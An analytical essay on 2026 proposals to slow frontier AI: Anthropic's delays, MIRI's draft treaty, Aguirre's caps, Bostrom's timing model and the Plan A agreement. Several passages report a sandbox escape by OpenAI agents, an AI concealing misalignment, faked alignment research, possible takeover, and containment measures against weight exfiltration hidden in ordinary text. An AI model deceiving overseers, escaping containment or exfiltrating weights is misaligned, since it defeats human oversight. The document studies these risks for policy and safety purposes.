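In November, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, until January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and stressed that no incident had prompted it. The delay was still in effect in early December, and Anthropic says it will extend it if security isn't good enough by January.

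The company is using the time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment. It has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety teams and is moving more than a hundred others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It now trains sensitive models on isolated computers and has dealt with more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems.

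Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. According to the Tech Trenches post, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The post still accepts that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models on 9 November.

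Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project estimates that the six weeks delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay.

The estimates of six weeks and three days are so far apart because the two men are measuring different things. Amodei is talking about Anthropic's place in the race, while Lifland is asking when AI becomes dangerous, which depends on more than pretraining. Anthropic's researchers can keep finding better methods while they wait, so a run that starts in January should be better than the one they would have started in November. Amodei concedes in a note that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time.

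Even a complete six-week stop would not change much at the current speed. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the stop would leave the horizon about 23% shorter than it would have been.

Amodei's other measure may have a larger effect, though it sounds smaller. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research into more capable models. He would like a law requiring every frontier company to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days.

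This works by slowing the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Suppose each new model makes research m times as fast as the last one did, and the company has to wait w days before using it. The company keeps working at the old pace during the wait, so each model costs it

w × (1 − 1/m) days

If m is 1.5, a 14-day wait delays progress by 4.7 days per model, or four weeks over six models. A 75-day wait delays it by 25 days per model. These numbers are invented, but Lifland's far more detailed model gives results of a similar size. He projects that if Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration, a superhuman AI researcher would arrive about two weeks later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the delays grow to about two months for the first and three and a half to five months for the second.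 He calls the assumptions behind that last estimate generous, because the rule would have to start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

The waiting period exempts alignment, security and safety work, so c, the share of a pause that also delays the safe system, is close to zero. Moving engineers to safety teams could even make it negative. OpenAI's halts did stop some safety work, although in August OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. The weak point of Anthropic's exemption is that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety, and a better way to train an obedient model can easily be a better way to train a capable one too.

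### From a pledge to a law

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, however worried it was.

By the autumn Amodei was asking everyone to slow down. He has called for "an extra year or two", and employees of frontier companies signed an open letter on the same theme, "Pacing the Frontier". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, however, Amodei (2026) describes a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that the risks can become very small with the right choices.

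Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland disagrees outright. He doesn't think anyone will know with high confidence how to align a superintelligence within a year or two, even with AI speeding up the research. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate.

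Amodei's proposed law would let the government block a model's release, or even its training and internal use. OpenAI's leaders replied the same day with *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki admits that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare, according to the Chinese edition of UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. OpenAI did not specify what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

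The companies can't easily settle this among themselves, because competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking antitrust law. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law would solve that problem, but President Trump has shown no wish for one. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. That same day he and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. It doesn't oblige anyone to pause, though it might help outsiders check whether a company had paused as promised.

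Diplomacy with China had made about as much progress. After Trump's meeting with President Xi in September, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. At the end of that month, Amodei welcomed the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation, but he still wanted the United States to pursue coordination on AI safety. A hotline may stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't require either to slow AI development.

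The politics could change quickly. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. But if Lifland and his colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, a law passed that year might still come after it.

### Weeks, years and a decade

| Delay | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's September halt | 11 days |
| Anthropic's delay to pretraining | At least 6 weeks |
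| American lead over Chinese models | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |
| Amodei's request | 1 to 2 years |
| Halt needed in the earlier Open Agency Architecture example | 18 months, plus the time to take effect |
| Dalrymple's worked case | 10 years |

Amodei wants a delay of a year or two, roughly nine to seventeen times as long as the one his company has managed. That is also longer than the American lead in most cases, so a purely American law could achieve it only if China also slowed down or fell further behind. Amodei wants to maintain export controls, which might widen the lead. Lifland thinks the work needs many years, far longer than any American lead. A plan in Axios' *First look* (2026) would spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so", but only through a verified agreement with China.

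If the threat is loss of control and the safe system has no head start, a frontier company with two extra years could probably fine-tune its newest model as a guardrail and test it properly. In the same time, ARIA's blue teams could finish their verified software and see some of it in use. Two years would not be enough for a verified world model or a ten-year route to the end of the acute risk period. A ten-year pause would require 87 consecutive six-week delays like Anthropic's.

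The companies spent the pauses repairing their own security, extending their monitoring and trying to align their next models. This work makes an accident inside OpenAI or Anthropic less likely, but it doesn't protect against a developer who skips it. The companies came closest to working on everyone's protection in the four months when Anthropic held Mythos back, because outside defenders had the model for part of that time, though patching lagged well behind.

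## Proposals for an international halt

The voluntary pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, but most of the safe systems described so far would take years to build. Some researchers have concluded that no such system will be ready in time unless governments stop frontier development everywhere. MIRI is the most telling example, because in 2017 it still hoped that a careful developer could build one first.

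### How MIRI changed its mind

In 2017, MIRI proposed ending the acute risk period with a minimal aligned AGI. By then, according to its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its senior staff thought AGI was more likely to arrive early than they had previously believed, partly because AI research was becoming more exciting and better funded.

In January 2024, MIRI (2024) called it "very unlikely" that alignment research would advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Policymakers had begun to discuss extinction risk since the release of ChatGPT, and MIRI thought governments had become more likely to pass meaningful regulation. It made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI one of its main objectives. MIRI did not entirely drop its earlier goal, because it also thought humanity had become more likely to take on a huge new project to end the acute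 risk period.

That April, MIRI wrote in its newsletter that it hoped governments would pause AI development long enough to find "some realistic path forward". By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier research.

MIRI had come to expect S so late that no company's lead could cover the gap, which left P, the delay, as the only term in the inequality to work on.

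Four of its researchers then drafted such an agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They give two main reasons for their pessimism about alignment. Developers cannot say with any certainty why a model made a particular choice, and they haven't solved much easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking a model into breaking its rules. The break-ins of 2026 fit this view, but Dalrymple has drawn the opposite conclusion from the same generation of models.

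### What the draft agreement would stop

Scher and colleagues want a halt to cover every country. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

The United States and China would run the agreement together, and each could veto decisions. Its main limits are in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

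- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, inspectors from both countries must approve the run in writing, and developers may use only methods on an approved list.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Nobody may give a model that already exists more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban's threshold is below the training compute of a model that was near the frontier in August 2025. People could keep using existing models. Within 120 days, owners would have to move every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, a common AI chip, into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at full speed, they would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

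The agreement would also ban some research, including work on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and protect whistleblowers. The top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, according to the draft.

The halt could last decades. Possible conditions for ending it include a strong alignment field with years of successes, a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and a single, globally monitored project to build it. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they don't think anyone can know in advance that five years will be enough. They also don't want to rely on AI to speed up alignment research. Early AGIs may be unable to solve the problem, and more capable ones may be too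 dangerous to use.

They also argue against waiting and pausing later. Once an AI can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors have to control what people use it for as well as what they train, which requires far more intrusive checks. In August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter. METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests that they now are. If signed today, the agreement would probably need the intrusive checks its authors had hoped to avoid.

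### Twenty years, or no AGI for now

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from 2024, begins with laws and institutions that should prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years, if governments carry them out correctly. That period would end in 2044, while the AI Futures Project's Plan A would delay superintelligence to 2040. A second phase of *A Narrow Path* would create international institutions to keep AI development under control. In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, Miotti, who founded the non-profit ControlAI, discusses the benefits of narrow AI, the case against self-improving AI and the need for a science of intelligence.

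In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) instead wants to prevent the development of AI that combines high autonomy, great generality and very high capability. Companies could still build systems with only one or two of these properties, which he calls Tool AI. These include self-driving cars, which are autonomous but narrow, and "oracles" that answer hard questions on any subject, which are general and capable but don't act.

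*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, proposes that governments cap training at 10^27 FLOP, more than any system had used by early 2025, and the speed at which a model runs at 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the output of 100,000 H100s. Developers of AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for any harm it did, even if they were not at fault, and executives could face criminal charges in the worst cases. The chips would help with enforcement, since their location could be checked. A chip that answers a signed message within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the sender, because no signal travels faster than light.

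Aguirre would also endorse *A Narrow Path*, which he says would send all frontier development through one international body, but he thinks it needs even more political will than his own plan.

| | Scher and colleagues | *A Narrow Path* | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | As long as necessary, potentially decades | 20 years for the first phase | Open-ended |
| Main limits | 10^24 FLOP for new models, plus a research ban | Outright prohibitions, with one body for frontier work | 10^27 FLOP, 10^20 FLOP per second, strict liability |
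| What comes next | One monitored project, once alignment has a record of success | Lasting international controls, then safe transformative AI | A decision on controllable AGI after scientific progress and global debate |

### Which safe systems survive the halt

While it lasts, a halt does part of a stabilization AI's job by preventing anyone from building the dangerous system. But it can also stop people from building the safe one. None of these proposals goes through the safe systems described in earlier sections, so the table below applies each proposal's rules to those systems.

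| Safe system | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Verified software, written by existing models | Allowed | Encouraged |
| AI controller for one electricity grid | Allowed, with approval for larger training runs | Allowed as a narrow system |
| Scientist AI made by fine-tuning an existing model | Allowed up to 10^23 FLOP, if the method is on the approved list | Allowed while it only answers questions |
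| Scientist AI trained from scratch at frontier scale | Banned without a special exemption | Allowed up to 10^27 FLOP |
| Minimal aligned AGI | Banned until the halt ends | Closed off until someone can guarantee control |

MIRI's draft agreement would ban the kind of system that MIRI wanted in 2017. The technical body that runs the agreement could exempt work it considers safe, even above 10^24 FLOP, but either the United States or China could veto the exemption. Each government might worry that the other's "safety project" was a way to evade the ban.

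The share of the halt that also delays the safe system, c, therefore depends on what people are trying to build. For verified software, c is close to zero because existing models already write the proofs. For a general protective AI, it is probably close to one under MIRI's rules, because people could work on theory and small models but not on the system itself. With c at nine-tenths, the pause in the earlier example had to last more than twenty years, so even the one proposed in *A Narrow Path* would be slightly too short.

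Aguirre's plan has a much lower c. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* proposes an American "Apollo project" for controllable AI. The project would develop proofs that a system has a working off-switch and use AI to rewrite existing software so that it is verifiably secure. This resembles ARIA's current programme, but on a national scale. Aguirre's plan is lenient enough to allow a passive oracle trained with 10^27 FLOP, which could be extremely capable, and users might turn it into an agent, as they could with Scientist AI. His speed limit and liability rules would have to prevent that.

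Under MIRI's stricter rules, people would do most of the work, and one idea is to make them smarter. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who want a treaty of unlimited duration, have suggested creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to manage the transition. If the first of them were born in 2030 and needed 25 years to grow up and train, they would start work in 2055, eleven years after the period in *A Narrow Path* ends. Ordinary researchers could start at once, but MIRI argues for a halt on the grounds that their progress has been far too slow.

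### Limits that weaken every year

A limit on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because a violator needs less computing power to train the same model. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, governments would have to lower the 10^24 limit to 10^22 within about four years to keep the best permitted model from improving. A cluster too small for the agreement to track can finish a run of that size in a week. After twenty years, a single H100 could train an equally capable model in less than a second. The trend will surely break down long before then, but nobody knows when.

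This is the reason for the research ban, which the draft's authors say they don't like. To make those four years last twenty, the ban would have to slow algorithmic progress to about a fifth of its recent speed. That seems possible for the large, expensive experiments at frontier companies, but harder for a few people with a new idea and ordinary computers, who the authors concede would be difficult to detect. One discovery can also use up several years of safety margin. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of normal progress.

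Existing AI makes the ban harder to enforce, because a secret group could use open-weight models to look for better algorithms on sixteen unmonitored chips. Each month of frontier progress before a halt begins gives such a group better AI models to work with.

Aguirre's four main measures don't include a research ban, so his caps would weaken faster. He cites a finding that the hardware cost of a given performance has fallen by about 30% a year. With algorithms also improving threefold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $700,000 in five years. He expects the caps to become harder to maintain over the next decade, and perhaps to need tightening, but he thinks the time gained would still leave people much better placed to control AI. His limit also starts a thousand times higher than MIRI's, a difference equal to about six years of algorithmic progress.

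P under a treaty may therefore be much shorter than the treaty's stated length. If a halt meant to last twenty years fails after six, a safe system that needs ten years would arrive four years too late, and the world may then have fewer researchers who understand frontier AI. Scher and colleagues recognise that world leaders might have to choose between tolerating the risk of a secret project and ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

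The authors considered a stricter version in which governments would destroy existing AI chips and shut down the factories that make them. A country that broke that agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips because people benefit from using today's AI, and because they believe inspectors can keep track of the chips.

### The deaths that delay does not prevent

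About 170,000 people die every day, so 1.2 billion would die during a twenty-year halt. Bostrom argues that a successful superintelligence could prevent most deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have risky surgery. The patient may sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but could die while waiting.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left to live. If it goes well, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of disaster, launching increases life expectancy if

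(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

so it is worth the risk up to a 97% chance that everyone dies.

The 97% figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years of life. Bostrom also considers a case in which superintelligence adds only 20 years, for a total of 60. With no change in the quality of life, the acceptable risk is then 33%. Few people would also accept a 97% risk of everyone dying for a 3% chance of a very long life. Bostrom allows for some of this caution in later versions of the model, which makes the best waiting times somewhat longer.

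A halt that ends one day is a different choice from never launching. If people can wait while safety research reduces the risk, they should wait another year as long as that year lowers the chance of disaster by more than

m₀(1 − x) − m₁

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now, 2.5%, and m₁ is the rate after a success, about 0.07%. When the risk is 20%, another year of waiting has to reduce it by at least 1.9 percentage points. The waits below are a recalculation from these basic assumptions, with no discounting of the future.

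| Risk at the start | Risk falls 2% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 26 years | 15 years | 4.7 years |

Each yearly fall in risk is a share of the risk that remains. If safety improves quickly, a short wait brings most of the benefit. If it improves slowly and the risk isn't extreme, waiting loses more lives than it saves. With a starting risk of 50%, no steady rate of progress justifies waiting longer than about ten years. A twenty-year halt makes sense in this model only if the risk is very high and falls slowly, which is roughly what MIRI believes.

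MIRI's draft says that even a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify the agreement, but at that level of risk, Bostrom's basic model favors launching at once unless a year of safety work would remove at least a fifth of the risk. Scher and colleagues point out that regulators already set strict rules for risks that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Bostrom would reply that halting AI would delay a cure for ageing, which nuclear regulation does not do.

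The larger disagreement is about whether to count future generations. Bostrom's model includes only people alive today. For someone who also cares about future generations, extinction is far worse than delay, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can then be worthwhile. A government's position probably falls between these views, since most voters care about their grandchildren but would not give up their own lives for people a million years from now.

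In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best strategy is to reach AGI quickly and then pause before full deployment, often for months or a few years. He expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks or months after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system, and to stay fast for about another year. His sharpest disagreement with MIRI about timing is over when to pause. If the threat is loss of control, a pause before deployment comes too late. Bostrom's plan works only if the developer can contain the AI while studying it, but OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox during a test in 2026.

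He doesn't present the model as policy advice, and he lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. Work might move into secret or military programmes. Better chips and algorithms could accumulate during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once the pause ends. A temporary pause might become permanent, or governments might build an oppressive apparatus to enforce it.

MIRI's draft answers some of these points. The bans on chip and algorithm research are meant to stop that build-up. Sensitive military data centres would still be verified, but foreign inspectors would have less physical access, which could leave a gap. On oppression, the draft accepts that governments could abuse the monitoring but argues that the present course is worse, because one to ten people might come to control a superintelligence.

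Aguirre grants that his plan would delay cures and calls this "a real cost". He argues that medical researchers with good AI tools can find many of the cures themselves, and that people can still build superintelligence later. Bostrom doubts that near-AGI systems would reduce death rates quickly, because clinical trials and distribution take years. But if AI tools did halve the death rate, the best wait in the table's middle case would rise from 9.4 years to about 15.

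## Plan A: an agreement that delays superintelligence to 2040

MIRI's draft agreement would halt frontier AI for as long as necessary, while Bostrom would reach AGI quickly and pause before full deployment. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and subtitled *Plan A*, proposes something in between. In its story, the United States and China agree to stop AI from improving itself in a runaway loop, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the story a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the United States makes only good choices in the story, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

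### The timetable

| When | State of AI | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Several shocks like the one caused by Claude Mythos Preview | AI dominates the American presidential election |
| 2029 | Close to automating AI research | Washington and Beijing make a deal |
| Early 2030 | At most about a year from superintelligence at the old pace | The pause takes full effect |
| Early 2030s | Rising under a shared ceiling | Companies train new models under inspection |
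| Mid-2030s | Level with the best human experts | Everybody stops at this level and uses the AI for alignment research |
| Around 2040 | Aligned, if the research succeeds | Governments give AI some final powers, and superintelligence follows |

The first deal is a rushed stopgap. According to *Executive summary*, an outsider's digest of the plan, each country declares its computing infrastructure and everyone stops training new models, though companies can still run the ones they have. Inspectors would probably check only that the chips are running models, not training them, which is simpler than judging which training is safe.

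Training resumes after long negotiations over permanent rules. Companies must then publish how they train their models and what their research clusters are doing, but model weights and customers' conversations stay private. Before going further, a company must make a solid safety case, an argument with evidence that its system is safe enough. The two governments raise the capability ceiling together, at the same rate.

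Under the plan, AI development pauses in the mid-2030s at what the authors call "top-expert-dominating AI". The pause would have to come at a lower level if guards could not reliably contain such systems. It ends only when people are very sure they have solved alignment, so 2040 is a guess, and the authors would let it continue indefinitely. Alexander writes of spending about ten years at this level, but his own dates leave only about five.

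In the story, the economy is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, while superintelligence is still delayed. Governments then limit computing power so that the economy no more than doubles each year. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, and the rest live on a "citizen's dividend". Several readers found this growth absurdly fast. Slower growth would not undermine the plan, and would make the agreement easier to police because there would be fewer new chips and robots to track.

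### An agreement first, a trusted AI later

Dalrymple and MIRI both wanted a safe AI that would end the danger from other AI systems. Under Plan A, inspectors and the threat of retaliation hold the dangerous systems back, so nobody needs a safe AI when the agreement starts. The agreement supplies P, the delay, and S can be as late as 2040. AI keeps improving up to expert level, which gives safety researchers better tools each year. As a result, c, the share of the delay that also holds up their work, should be much lower than under MIRI's draft.

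The plan still needs a stabilization AI, but postpones it. Around 2040, governments hand an aligned AI what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", the final say on matters such as nuclear weapons, while people keep running everyday policy. He argues that it is people who break treaties, run secret projects and start nuclear wars. An aligned AI that controls the missiles can refuse to launch them for a would-be dictator. The agreement therefore has to last only until such an AI can take over these decisions.

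People have to trust AI with more and more before 2040. At first they need only trust it with ordinary work. In the mid-2030s, expert-level systems do alignment research, but Plan A assumes they may be hostile and relies on containment. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything these systems do and report anything suspicious to people. The companies keep the systems' written reasoning readable, and red teams test the security by attacking it. Guards search people for storage devices, and the connection out of the building is so slow that copying a model's weights over it would take decades.

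That last limit is stricter than it sounds. The connection could carry only about 16 kilobytes a second if a hypothetical 10-terabyte model were to take twenty years to leave. A centre that answers a million customers at ten words a second each sends out thousands of times more than that, so its guards would have to notice weights hidden in ordinary text.

The next step is to get these systems to do good alignment research without faking it. In a July interview quoted by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo imagines a billion human-level AI researchers who think a hundred times as fast as people. They would do 100 billion researcher-years of work in one calendar year, so most of the five years is for people to find out whether they can believe the results.

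Voters and politicians would also be taking advice from AI forecasters by then, and in the story this advice makes the good political decisions possible. People would therefore have to trust AI earlier than the handover requires. A misaligned adviser could do a lot of damage even if it never left its data centre.

### The authors' own odds

The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone, but thinks every alternative is worse. Together, these estimates give a 4 to 17% chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe.

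In a comment under Mowshowitz's survey of objections, *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a team member also estimated around a 50% chance that the agreement dissolves or seriously weakens by 2040, and around a 10% chance that a secret project reaches expert-level AI undetected by then.

The 50% and 15% estimates are hard to reconcile, although they may not come from the same person. If half of agreements fail and only 15% of cases end in catastrophe, then at least 70% of the failures must avoid catastrophe, even if agreements that hold never end in one. Yet Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AI would more likely than not turn on people. For both estimates to be right, a failed agreement would have to leave the world much safer than it is now.

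Plan A deals with the risk of a new race mainly by making progress reversible. Computing power keeps growing under the agreement, so a new race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much of it. Each side would therefore build its new data centres where the other can destroy them. America's might be in Mongolia, for example, within easy reach of China. If the deal collapsed, both sides would lose what they had built since signing it, but they would keep ten years of published research. Plan A tries to limit this problem by steering companies towards larger training runs and away from better algorithms.

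Kokotajlo has changed his mind about what should come first. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, Washington might have only about six months to get China's agreement before a Chinese company caught up. His list of interim measures includes:

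- limits on how companies divide their computing power, for example 80% for customers and 20% for research;
- chip tracking, and a clear decision to enforce export controls or repeal them;
- protection for whistleblowers, and more AI expertise inside government;
- work on verification devices, including kits that restrict existing data centres to running models.

The team behind Plan A has less to offer if there is no agreement. It sketched several alternatives, from a full shutdown (Plan S) to an outright race (Plan D), but in much less detail. Kokotajlo says a shutdown might even be better than Plan A. A supplement on alignment covers the case where a developer has far less time. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says it would welcome scenarios for plans that are less desirable but easier to carry out.

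### Whether the deal would come in time

The story's timetable already looks behind actual progress. In the story, AI speeds up AI research by a factor of 1.2 in 2027, according to a reader's description of the site. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was about 2 in October 2026, and even the low end of its range is above 1.2, though the two measures may differ.

In July, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, and in November his group forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If these forecasts are right, a deal made in 2029 would come after the system it was supposed to prevent. Negotiators would have to move the whole schedule forward by about two years, under a president who has shown no wish to slow AI down.

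A crude stop is technically possible in 2027 as a stopgap. It needs little new technology, because about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments can declare. The equipment for monitoring training in detail would take another one to two years, according to Alexander. The obstacle is political, and one commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the plan thought that even a pause within two years would take a political miracle.

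It is also unclear whether China would agree. Plan A argues that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. Mowshowitz cites two critics who doubt that the countries could agree on terms, because America would insist on staying ahead, while China would accept equality but not a permanent American lead. He concedes that if they are right, there is probably no deal both sides would sign, at least for now, but notes that many agreements have looked impossible until shortly before they happened.

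A LessWrong commenter argued that a treaty that makes ordinary Chinese people rich might still weaken Xi and the people around him, who would have to sign it. Another commenter replied that without a treaty, those leaders would lose to an American superintelligence, which is worse for them. That reply is persuasive only if the leaders already believe that superintelligence is close, and the same commenter thought they didn't.

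Naam considers the threat from superintelligence made up and Plan A's restrictions authoritarian. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog found universal monitoring by two governments at least as frightening as superintelligence. Mowshowitz accepts that anyone who doesn't expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A, since it would then have very little benefit to set against its drawbacks. But he disputes that controls on chips make a country authoritarian, given how much governments already regulate.

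### Secret projects

Plan A estimates that inspectors could find about 98.5% of existing chips. In the version where China cheats, its secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, out of 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The project has roughly a thirtieth of the computing power that a leading company had before the deal. One reader calculated that the project would need until about 2044 to reach superintelligence, and asked why it should take more than ten years to finish a year's work when everyone else's research is public.

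A member of the team replied that computing power drives most of the progress. The strength of this reply depends on how research speed scales with computing power, which is uncertain. If research speed is proportional to computing power, one year's work would take thirty years with a thirtieth of the power. If it varies with the square root of computing power, the same work would take only five and a half years, and a project that started in 2030 would finish well before 2040. These calculations are simplified, and the team's model is far more detailed, but *Additional research for Plan A* says that the team's members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

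Chips also wear out. A commenter thought most fail after about five years of use, which would cripple a secret project that couldn't replace them. The authors had argued that cheating isn't worth it for China when the chance of success is less than 10%. A reader of the authors' blog replied that cheating makes sense even if the secret project fails, because the agreement slows America anyway. The reader is right that low odds alone may not deter cheating. China would also have to fear the consequences of getting caught, such as losing the data centres it has declared.

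A new algorithm may be a bigger danger than hidden chips. One LessWrong commenter thinks that if research stays open, somebody will probably publish a method efficient enough to create superhuman AI on modest hardware, so he would rather restrict what researchers may tell one another. Another commenter objected that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could use it in secret. Kokotajlo is open to stricter limits on research if the political will exists, but he worries that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The team also thinks sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare.

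Openness also lets other companies and countries catch up with the frontier. Plan A is designed to do this, to reduce the risk of a few people controlling all the most capable AI. But it also reduces L, the lag between the first dangerous system and the next, almost to nothing. If the agreement collapsed, no careful developer would have a lead to use for safety work, and dozens of companies might be able to build superintelligence instead of two or three.

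### Too long or too short

Mitchell Porter, commenting on Mowshowitz's survey, thinks the plan lasts too long to stay under control. He doesn't believe that millions of AIs as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann could work for years without taking over, however good the rules are. The team asked who would build the superintelligence, since the legal computers are closely watched and the illegal ones are too few. This answers the fear that somebody will train a forbidden model, but it is less convincing about AIs that gain power by doing their permitted jobs very well, and 92% of Americans would have no paid work by then.

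Alexander's other reasons for hurrying are that the agreement could collapse and that its rules would weaken every year, as MIRI's limits would. START and its successor limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If the agreement has a 50% chance of surviving ten years and the yearly risk of collapse stays the same, it has a 71% chance of surviving five years and a 25% chance of surviving twenty.

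Kokotajlo isn't sure that ten years would be enough. He thinks it probably wouldn't be if people had to do the research alone, and he expects a few years to be enough only if aligned AIs help with the research. He doubts shorter schedules even more. An AI that knows it is misaligned may hide this until it is too late, so its developers can't rely on finding and fixing each fault as it appears. They may also have to stop and start again several times. Overall, he thinks people will not solve these problems in time.

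A contributor who spent months on Plan A would prefer a shutdown of more than 25 years, or a tight limit on the chip supply that might gain 15 to 30 years. Another commenter thought that regulating algorithms would slow progress by a factor of two at most. He preferred to dismantle the chip industry, an option Scher and colleagues rejected, because he thought governments are much better at controlling factories than ideas. Kokotajlo called dismantling the industry plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but he worried that 100,000 hidden chips would matter far more if nobody else had any.

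This looks like the strongest alternative, because if the agreement failed, a new race couldn't start until somebody had rebuilt the industry. But people would have no expert-level AI to help with alignment, and Kokotajlo doubts they could finish that work in ten years without it.

### The same ten years in ARIA's model

In Dalrymple's worked example, T is ten years, about as long as Plan A's delay, but people would have to finish different things in each period.

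| | Dalrymple's worked case | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Start | When both players choose safe design | About 2030 |
| What keeps rivals waiting | Self-interest | Inspection and the threat to destroy data centres |
| Finished after ten years | Safe systems that can defend everyone against rogue AI | AI that people trust with final authority |
| Chance of disaster on the careful path | 0.6% | About 15% |

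In Dalrymple's model, the players give up most of AI's value while they wait. Plan A would bring extraordinary wealth during the wait, which makes it much easier to keep rivals in the agreement. By Dalrymple's formula, two rivals who put the risk of racing at 10% would wait ten years if the wait earned them about 78% of what unrestricted AI could. But that calculation uses his 0.6% chance of disaster under the agreement. If the chance were 15%, racing would look safer to them, and no amount of wealth in the meantime would change that. The rivals would probably think Plan A safer than Kokotajlo does, but they would have to think it much safer to agree to wait.

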